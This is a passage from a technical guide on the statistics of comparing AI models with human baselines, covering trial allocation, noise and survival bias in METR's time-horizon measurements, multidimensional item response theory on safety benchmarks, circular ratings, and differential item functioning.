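| 30 people, 1 game each | 73 |

Even an unlimited number of games against one person leaves an error of 200 points, because that person may be unusually strong or weak for the club.

If people cost nothing to recruit, one trial each is always best. In practice the evaluator has to find, screen and train each person, so the best number of trials per person is

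m = √(cost of recruiting a person / cost of a trial × σ²(trial) / σ²(person))

If recruiting each person costs $500 and each trial costs $100, the best number of trials per person in the chess example is about four. A budget of $9,000 then pays for ten people with four trials each and gives a standard error of 84 points. With the same budget, fifteen people with one trial each would give 104 points, and six people with ten trials each would give 93.

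Whether extra money is better spent on more people or more trials depends on how many of each the evaluator already has. With six people and ten trials each, spending $1,500 on a seventh person lowers the standard error from 93 to 86, while spending it on 15 more trials with the same six lowers it only to 91. With fifteen people and one trial each, spending $600 on six repeat trials lowers the standard error from 104 to 95, while spending it on one new person lowers it only to 100.

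Persuasion is at the other extreme. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuaders within a group differed by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, while their confidence intervals imply that single conversations vary by very roughly 20 points. On those figures, about 98% of the variance in the debaters' average came from the conversations and 2% from the choice of debaters. Even if adding a debater cost no more than adding a conversation, it would be most efficient for each debater to have about 30 conversations, compared with the average of 18 they had.

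Individual results are so noisy that choosing the debater with the highest average mostly selects for luck. After 18 conversations, a debater's average has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the luckiest of 56 equally good debaters would seem about 11 points better than the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for this by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average. After the correction, the highest of their 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI.

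The formula is for comparisons with a population. If the question is whether a model can beat one particular grandmaster, differences between people don't matter, and every trial should be against that grandmaster.

### Noise in human completion times

Software evaluations often use people's completion times instead of win rates. METR times people on each task and takes the geometric mean, which is less sensitive than the ordinary average to a few very slow attempts. If it has no successful attempt at a task, a researcher estimates the time. In a March 2026 note, METR calculated that 80% of attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true time, and 80% of estimates within a factor of about four. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviations are 0.78 for an attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. The next table shows what these figures imply for different numbers of attempts.

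| Source of the time | Factor that contains 80% of errors |
|---|---|
| One researcher's estimate | 3.8 |
| One successful attempt | 2.7 |
| Two successful attempts | 2.0 |
| Four | 1.6 |
| Ten | 1.4 |

One timed attempt therefore gives almost as much information as two independent estimates. The 0.78 reflects both differences between people and luck on the day. Someone who has solved a task can't attempt it afresh, so separating the two would require the same people to work on many tasks.

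Participants spend some of their time on things other than the work being measured. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. For such tasks, clearer instructions may improve the baseline more than extra participants would.

Random errors in individual task times partly cancel out over a large set of tasks. They can still bias the results of the strongest models, because the longest recorded times are more likely than others to be too high. METR estimated this bias by adding artificial noise to the task times, measuring its effect, and extrapolating back to times without noise. This lowered the estimated time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain,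 because adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data from 29 November 2026, separated random error from systematic error in the choice of people. Including the random uncertainty in human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a four-hour horizon could be anything from 1.7 to 9.2 hours. Collecting more attempts from the same kind of person cannot correct a systematic error.

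The estimated speed of progress is much more reliable. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, because an error that multiplies all task times by the same factor does not affect it. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, the harder tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, and progress would look slower than it is. An evaluator can avoid this problem by assigning people to tasks at random or by giving everyone a few tasks in common.

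### Failed attempts and weak incentives

METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the professionals were probably better than the average engineer, but a January 2026 post from METR accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster.

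Only 286 of the 454 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR leaves out the failures when it calculates how long tasks take. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because slow people are the most likely to run out of time or patience.

| Everyone stops after | Share who finish | Geometric mean of successful times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 2.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
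| 16 hours | 96% | 3.7 hours |

A four-hour limit almost halves the apparent length of the task. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, reduces this bias by treating a failure after three hours as evidence that the person would have needed more than three hours. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, the models' time horizons rose by 28–47%.

Whether this correction is right depends on why people failed. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures partly because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. Someone who lacks the expertise is outside the intended population, and counting them makes the task look too long, but someone who would have finished with another hour should be counted. Evaluators should record why each person stopped, since this takes almost no effort at the time and the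 reasons are very hard to reconstruct later. In METR's case, counting failures raises the horizons and correcting for noise probably lowers those of the strongest models, so applying only one of the corrections may not make the estimate more accurate.

The bonus scheme made the problem worse. Participants earned bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than others, so on a difficult task they could earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving to an easier one. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the participants' own time horizon was about 1.5 hours, when it should have been about eight, the longest time they were paid to spend on a task. Taken at face value, the 1.5-hour figure implied that AI models would overtake skilled professionals within seven months of early 2025, but the researchers considered it artificially low.

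METR measures how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to a fixed level, such as 50%. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that human success rates, even from imperfect data, are a better guide to human-level performance than a fixed target. On that basis, it estimates that models would reach that level in roughly 2026 or 2027. A comment in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* concedes that such horizons are quite sensitive to the human baseline, though a stronger baseline moved the estimated date only from early to late 2026.

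The argument for a human comparison is sound, but these people's success rates are a poor basis for it. They reflect willingness to continue as well as skill. Completion times are less affected, because anyone who finished had kept working. Evaluators who want to use success rates should pay people for the time they spend, up to the limit, and add a bonus for success large enough that giving up early is never the better choice.

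### Making the human side stronger

When a model beats every available individual, the evaluator can strengthen the human side by combining several people's work, giving them better tools or allowing them more time. These methods work like a handicap in Go or chess, and as with a handicap, the evaluator has to measure how much of an advantage they give.

The simplest team is several people who work separately and are scored on their best result. If five experts each have an independent 20% chance of passing a task, at least one passes 67% of the time, an improvement of about 365 Elo points. The gain is much smaller if the experts usually fail the same tasks. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise the best answer, such as an automatic score. Five eight-hour attempts cost roughly $5,700 at the wage Kwa and colleagues use for a Google engineer, about $144 an hour.

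Giving people better tools can be cheaper than adding more people, and the most powerful tool is now another AI model. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. People with AI assistants are strong comparators, but they no longer represent purely human performance, and their strength changes with every new assistant.

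Lengthening the time limit is a way to keep comparing models with people. The best-known example is RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning research tasks that METR published in 2024. One task is to repair a language model whose internal representations of words are in the wrong order. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents can therefore look far better or clearly worse than the experts, depending on which time limit is reported.

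RE-Bench's experts could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. A fair match could also be defined by equal spending rather than equal time. More than 80% of the successful AI runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, on RE-Bench and other tasks, cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost. On equal budgets, an agent could often make ten or more attempts for each human attempt.

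Comparing the strongest models with people who worked for eight hours no longer shows the upper limit of what those models can do. METR counts a RE-Bench attempt as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Five of the tasks were still in its test set in March 2026. METR reported that Claude Opus 4.5 always passed one of them and passed each of the other four between 0% and 50% of the time. Its successor, Opus 4.6, passed each of those four between 86% and 100% of the time. An evaluator needs harder tasks, or people who are given much more than eight hours, to find an upper limit for models at this level or above.

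One long session can provide baselines for several time limits. If the evaluator saves a person's score after two, four, eight and sixteen hours, the scores show how long people need to match the model, which is more informative than a win or loss at a single time limit. The early scores may be too low, because someone with sixteen hours has little reason to have a good answer ready after two. A few separate two-hour sessions would show how large that effect is.

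## Using human working time as the measure of difficulty

METR also uses human completion times to decide how hard a task is for AI. Ordinary item response theory estimates a task's difficulty from earlier test-takers' results, so tasks that every earlier model failed all look equally hard. Kwa and colleagues avoided this by fixing each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time skilled people need to complete it. A 16-hour task therefore ranks as harder than an eight-hour one before any AI model has attempted either. The scale is useful only if human time predicts which tasks are hard for AI models, and the test still needs tasks long enough to challenge the strongest models.

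### The time-horizon model

METR uses this formula for an AI model's chance of passing a task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and ln is the natural logarithm. This is the two-parameter model with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope varies by AI model instead of by task. The formula therefore assumes that every task is equally discriminating.

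Because t is already known, METR can fit each AI model separately, with only h and the slope to find. A March 2026 note from METR gives the procedure:

1. Run the model on each of about 230 tasks, typically eight times, and record the share of runs that pass.
2. Give each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks. Sixteen related tasks then count as much as four unrelated ones.
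3. Find the h and the slope that maximise the sum, over all tasks, of weight × [pass rate × ln p + (1 − pass rate) × ln(1 − p)], where p is the predicted chance of success.
4. Redraw the families, tasks and runs at random many times and repeat the fit. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

The fitted curve then gives a time horizon for any success rate q:

horizon at success rate q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/slope)

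The bracket equals 1 at 50%, so the 50% horizon is h, and it equals one quarter at 80%. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to an h of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or roughly 70 minutes. Each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success by 2^−0.6, or 0.66, so the predicted chance of success is 40% on a 24-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour one. A model with the same slope and twice the horizon would be only about 72 Elo points stronger.

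The same formula puts the 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 20 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result. AI agents usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than people do, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 12 hours.

### When the hard tasks run out

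METR's original set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, dates from March 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of those tasks had taken people eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15. The table shows the effect on Claude Opus 4.5's results, using figures METR published with the release.

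| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Estimated 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 95% interval | 1.8 to 21.1 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Upper limit divided by estimate | 4.4 | 2.3 |

The upper limit improved more than the lower one because the old suite already had plenty of tasks shorter than five hours. Only failures on longer tasks can show that a model's horizon is not much higher than the estimate.

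The improvement lasted about a month, until METR added Opus 4.6 in February. After METR corrected a curve-fitting error in early March, the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate, a larger ratio than Opus 4.5 had before the expansion. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March had raised that guess to more than 100 hours.

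The interval is so wide because curves with very different horizons can give the same success rate on one-hour tasks. For example, a curve with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 matches one with a horizon of 66 hours and a slope of 0.36 at that length.

| Human time | Chance of success if the horizon is 12 hours | If it is 66 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 82% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 68% |
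| 30 hours | 37% | 57% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 46% |

With 31 long tasks, the standard error of the pass rate is about nine percentage points, even if the tasks are unrelated. METR's long tasks all took eight to 30 hours, a range where the curves differ by 12 to 20 points. The suite could therefore barely distinguish a horizon of half a day from one of more than a working week. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

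Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for older models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties. An evaluator who adds tasks should therefore rerun some older models on the new suite, because otherwise a change in the tasks can look like a change in the speed of progress.

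A few tasks can greatly change the estimated horizon at the top of the range. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by 5–10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop comes from the RE-Bench research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction.

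### How failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

METR tested how much the easiest tasks influence the estimate by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, it lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

This can happen because the fit can change the slope as well as the estimated ability. If the slope were fixed, an extra success would always raise the estimated ability. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9%, but by only 2.3 on a task with a predicted rate of 90%. A few unexpected failures on trivial tasks therefore favour a flatter curve, which predicts less success on short tasks and more on long ones. The next table compares the original curve with one with a 9-hour horizon and a slope of 1, close to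 METR's result for the altered data.

| Human time | Original curve | Curve without failures under 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 69% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 23% |

The curves nearly match between four and eight hours, then separate again beyond eight hours, where METR has few tasks. The same change to the data had little effect on the 50% horizons of other models, which were further below the length of the suite's longest tasks.

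METR tried several remedies, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that give such failures less weight. The choice of method changed the estimated 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. The simplest remedy, using the same slope for every AI model, best predicted results on task families that METR had left out of the fit. With this method, the estimated 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours.

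The error that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had the opposite effect. The fit had included a penalty on steep slopes, which flattened every curve. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

When a suite has few long tasks, an evaluator should use the slope fitted to models that the suite measures well, and should check each failure on a trivial task before including it. A failure caused by the grader or the testing software is not evidence of how the model would do on a 20-hour task.

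### Letting the results set the scale

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Their first version uses the formula

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − slope × f(log₂ t)

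where f is a flexible curve that never falls as t increases and has the same shape for every AI model. In METR's formula, f is a straight line. Their second version also gives each task its own difficulty, since tasks of equal length can differ, and allows for similarities within task families and between repeated runs.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so tasks that take people 2 minutes are, on average, about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

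To check the curve, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to about four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted results on the rest. Both versions of the curve did better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new horizon estimates for some of these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, all the methods gave nearly the same curve.

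Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis also produced ability scores that do not depend on converting difficulty into hours. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The trend in METR's estimates may therefore reflect ability well, even where the estimates in hours are inaccurate.

Part of the flat stretch may come from the time people spent on instructions and submitting answers in short tasks. If that overhead varies for reasons that don't matter to an AI, human time in this range is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

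A flat stretch of f makes horizons imprecise even when abilities are well measured. Suppose an error in a model's measured ability would normally change its horizon by a factor of 1.3. Where f is a fifth as steep, the same error changes the horizon by a factor of 1.3⁵, or about 3.7.

Evaluators should space tasks by how hard AI models find them, not simply by doubling the human time. On METR's data, tasks that take humans 2, 4, 8, 16 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for models. They measure a model near that level precisely, but do little to distinguish between two much stronger models. Evaluators can check this cheaply by running several older models of different strengths on a few tasks of each length. If pass rates barely fall from one length to the next, they can skip the intermediate lengths and spend the money on harder tasks.

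Such checks are impossible for tasks that all current models fail. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the nearly straight relationship may not continue beyond the current limit of about 30 hours, and that checks based on a straight-line model would not reveal a new flat or steep stretch. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times are robust to errors in human times, but a flat stretch at the top would still make horizons rise sharply after a small gain in ability.

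Cotra argues that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a month-long software project usually splits into parts that different people can do. METR already excludes work that splits trivially, and would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need.

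### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and it still uses human time as the measure of difficulty. It added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

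Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news outlet The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (about 40 hours). That is well above the 16 hours at which METR had considered its previous task suite unreliable. The length of task the strongest models can finish, measured in human working time, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

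Estimated times make the scale less reliable than measured times do. If METR's estimates for the new long tasks were all 50% too high, for example, the strongest models' horizons would be too high by a similar proportion. The growth rate would also be overstated, because weaker models' horizons depend mainly on shorter tasks with better-measured times.

The results also apply mainly to work with a clear way to check success. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the weaker results on open-ended work. A 40-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can spend a week choosing a research direction.

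### Where to put ten new tasks

Suppose a model has a true horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6, and has attempted 20 tasks of one hour, 20 of four hours and 20 of 16 hours, once each. The evaluator can afford ten more tasks. For each task, let w be p(1 − p) and d be ln h − ln t, which is positive for tasks shorter than the horizon. If the evaluator has to estimate the slope too, then

variance of ln h = 1 / (slope² × (Σw − (Σwd)² / Σwd²))

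The term after the minus sign is the information lost because the slope is unknown. In the existing suite every task is shorter than the horizon, so every d is positive and the loss is large, at 7.3 of the 9.6 units of Σw. A task longer than the horizon has a negative d, which makes Σwd smaller and reduces the loss.

| Length of the ten new tasks | Chance of success | Upper 95% limit, slope unknown | Upper 95% limit, slope known |
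|---|---|---|---|
| No new tasks | | 348 hours | 115 hours |
| 1 hour | 90% | 322 | 110 |
| 16 hours | 63% | 251 | 103 |
| 40 hours | 50% | 178 | 102 |
| 80 hours | 40% | 150 | 103 |
| 160 hours | 30% | 138 | 104 |
| 320 hours | 22% | 134 | 105 |

If the slope is unknown, the best tasks are much longer than the horizon, though going beyond 160 hours adds almost nothing. Task length hardly matters between 16 and 320 hours once the slope is known, and knowing the slope narrows the interval more than any ten tasks do. But a slope borrowed from older models is reliable only if the curve stays straight beyond 16 hours, and the evaluator can check that only by running tasks longer than that.

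Five tasks of 80 hours and five of 160 would be a sensible choice. If the slope is unknown, they give an upper limit of 143 hours, nearly as good as the limit from ten tasks of 160 hours. They also test the curve at two new lengths. Having one person attempt each task would cost about $60,000 at the $50 an hour implied by Lee's estimate.

The best choice changes if the evaluator is short of human working hours rather than tasks. With 800 hours available, twenty 40-hour tasks give an upper limit of 134 hours, ten 80-hour tasks give 150 and five 160-hour tasks give 179. Most of the new tasks should then be near the model's horizon, with a few longer ones to check the curve. The longer tasks will also stay useful for longer. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the strongest models will go from 40 hours to 80 in less than four months and to 160 in just over seven.

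## When one scale of ability does not fit

The methods described so far mostly give each test-taker one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty. In the Rasch model, tasks then have the same order of difficulty for everyone. If a novice finds one task harder than another, so do experts and AI models. A single scale can fail to fit because test-takers have several distinct abilities, because results form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), because people and models find different things hard, or because a test-taker isn't doing its best.

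### Several abilities

Suppose model A has an ability of 2 in coding and 0 in biology, and model B has the reverse. On tasks with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, A passes 73% of the coding tasks and 27% of the biology tasks, while B passes 27% and 73%. On a test with equal numbers of each, both models pass half the tasks and get an estimated ability of 1. That estimate implies a 50% chance of success on every task, which is wrong for both models in both subjects.

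Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker several abilities. With two, the formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁ × ability₁ + a₂ × ability₂ − d)))

Here a₁ and a₂ are the task's discriminations for the two abilities, and a larger d makes the task harder. In this version, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. For a task that needs both skills, it can be better to multiply the separate chances of getting each part right. A model with a 90% chance of getting the biology right and a 10% chance of getting the code right then succeeds 9% of the time.

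The largest study of this kind on safety tests is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers 192 models and 5,255 questions from eight benchmarks. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then asked how many underlying abilities would explain the pattern. For the 134 models with complete results, one ability explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three abilities refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A single ability fits badly, but they couldn't settle whether two or three fits best.

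Models that do well on some of the benchmarks tend to do badly on others. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and abilities on the two have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77. If an average safety score includes more benchmarks like the first two, a model can therefore raise its score by refusing more requests of all kinds.

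Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores made the average of all eight benchmarks much easier to estimate. With 25 random questions, the correlation with the full ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than from any method of choosing questions. But a model can raise its reversed average by refusing harmless requests, which few people would call safety. Reporting refusal and over-refusal separately avoids this problem.

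Short tests worked well once each measured a single ability. The researchers chose 25 questions for each of the three abilities and compared the resulting rankings of held-out models with the rankings from the full benchmarks.

| Ability | Correlation, 25 chosen questions | Correlation, 25 random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

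Ten adaptively chosen questions estimated a model's full score on each of three benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard) with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random choice did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks tested.

The abilities an analysis finds depend on which benchmarks it includes. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, analysed 100 models on 16 benchmarks and found two main abilities, safety and general reasoning. Scores on WMDP, the test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning, because the version Ai2 used counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the desired response. A high score could mean that the model is safe, ignorant, or both. Anyone testing for dangerous capabilities should record refusals separately from wrong answers.

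### What extra abilities cost

Thirty evenly matched trials with a discrimination of 1 measure one ability with a standard error of 63 Elo points. Splitting those trials evenly among three unrelated abilities raises the standard error to 110 points for each, and getting it back to 63 takes 90 trials in total. The three short safety tests likewise need 75 questions in total.

Correlated abilities take fewer trials to measure, because a result on one is also evidence about the others, but the saving can be small. Suppose two abilities each vary across models with a standard deviation of one unit. If their correlation is 0.65, as it is for refusal strictness and contextual harm, knowing a model's first ability perfectly gives the evaluator about as much information about the second as three trials with even odds of success. With a correlation of 0.89, it is equivalent to about fifteen such trials.

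Calibration also becomes harder. If every question can depend on every ability, the evaluator has to estimate thousands of extra numbers from the same few models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports from 18,000 simulated conditions that even one-ability methods that scale to large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and task values when the models are few or their abilities are unevenly spread.

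It helps to decide in advance which tasks measure which ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of predicting 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench questions. The table gives the log-loss, a measure of prediction error, on held-out results.

| Model of the results | Values to estimate | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter formula | 877 | 0.470 |
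| One ability, with a guessing parameter | 1,275 | 0.322 |
| Three abilities, any question can use any of them | 2,631 | 0.284 |
| Three abilities, one for each type of question | 1,039 | 0.258 |

The three types were direct harmful requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright questions differed most clearly from the rest, probably because a model's response depends partly on which texts it memorised in training. Even with those questions removed, using two abilities gave slightly better predictions than using one (0.278 against 0.293).

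Thirty trials are too few to reveal the structure of a model's abilities, so in practice an evaluator has to choose between one score and two or three scores for groups of tasks fixed in advance. One score is often enough if the aim is to predict results on the same mixture of tasks. When Ai2 ranked models by their predicted performance on random held-back questions, the plain average did slightly better than the multidimensional model. Separate scores are worth the extra work when a decision depends on one skill.

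### Circular results

If rock, paper and scissors were players, all three would get the same rating, which wrongly predicts that every game is even. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) uses this game to show that ratings also depend on who else is in the pool.

Suppose every pair plays equally often, the favourite in each pairing wins 99% of the time, and the pool contains two copies of scissors. Because rock has more opponents it can beat, the Bradley–Terry model puts it 179 Elo points above paper, even though paper wins 99% of its games against rock. With ten copies of scissors, the gap is about 735 points. Unlike the bias from adaptive pairing, this one doesn't come from some pairs playing more often than others.

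AI companies often release several closely related models, so real pools contain near-copies too. A new model that does well against one popular family will look stronger than it would in a more varied pool.

Circles also occur between real game programs. The paper looks at two versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and an older program called Zen. One AlphaGo version used a value network, which judges positions, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves.

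| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo prediction | Extended Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended version gives each player a rating and two further numbers, x and y:

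ln(odds that i beats j) = rating of i − rating of j + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ)

The term in brackets can represent a circle of wins, as in rock-paper-scissors. There, the three players have equal ratings, and their points (x, y) are evenly spaced around a circle. Estimating three numbers per player takes more games than estimating one, so this method is more useful for a large tournament than for a test with thirty trials.

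KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person, has a more extreme weakness. In 2022, researchers trained an adversary purely to exploit it. The adversary won most of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary. KataGo's rating was accurate for games against ordinary opponents, but did not indicate that such a weak player could beat it. If a loss would be serious, an evaluator should reserve some trials for opponents that specialise in finding weaknesses, and report the worst result next to the rating.

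To check for circles, take any three players who have all met. If one rating per player is enough, then

ln(odds A beats B) + ln(odds B beats C) + ln(odds C beats A) = 0

In a circle of three players where each favourite wins 60% of the time, the natural log-odds of the three favourites winning sum to 1.22. Detecting that with 80% probability takes about 66 games per pairing, or 200 in all, so a small match will reveal only strong circles. In large pools, some groups will look like circles by chance. Eight players form 56 groups of three, and about three of those groups would fail a test at the 5% level even if there were no circles.

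*Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes Nash averaging, a rating method whose results do not change when copies are added. It finds a mixture of players that no opponent can beat on average, and scores everyone against that mixture. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the two copies of scissors share a single third of the weight, and all the players come out equal. When the researchers applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, the human baseline tied with the best agents. They took this as a sign that the usual set of games favours what AI agents are good at.

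Nash averaging is risky with noisy data because its weights can jump after a tiny change in the results. For a small evaluation, a table of head-to-head scores with the number of games in each pairing is better. The evaluator can also recalculate the ratings with each opponent left out in turn. If removing one opponent changes who comes first, the ranking depends mostly on who was in the pool.

### Tasks that are hard for people and easy for models

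How hard a task is for people correlates only moderately with how hard it is for models. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.52 between people's difficulty ratings for mathematics problems and language models' accuracy on them. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the scores of people and language models across 19 combinations of task and language. Asking a model to predict what people will find hard doesn't solve this. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's predictions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the difficulties measured for students, and the models' predictions were closer to each other than to the students' results.

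A task shows differential item functioning when two groups of equal ability have different chances of passing it. Educational testers use the idea to find unfair questions, such as a mathematics problem written in complicated English that second-language speakers fail more often than native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applies it with people as the reference group and chatbots as the comparison group.

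A lower pass rate for one group is not enough, because that group may simply be weaker. The standard screen, the Mantel–Haenszel method, therefore compares people and models within bands of similar ability. Take one task with these results:

| Ability band | People who pass | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Higher | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The method combines the bands into one odds ratio, where N is the number of test-takers in a band:

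odds ratio = Σ(people passing × models failing / N) / Σ(people failing × models passing / N)

Here the ratio is 7.35/2.35, or 3.1. Its natural logarithm is 1.14, so the task is about 1.1 units (200 Elo points) harder for models than for people of the same ability. The standard error is about half a unit, even with 80 test-takers. With ten people and ten models it would be about one unit, so the same result could easily be due to chance.

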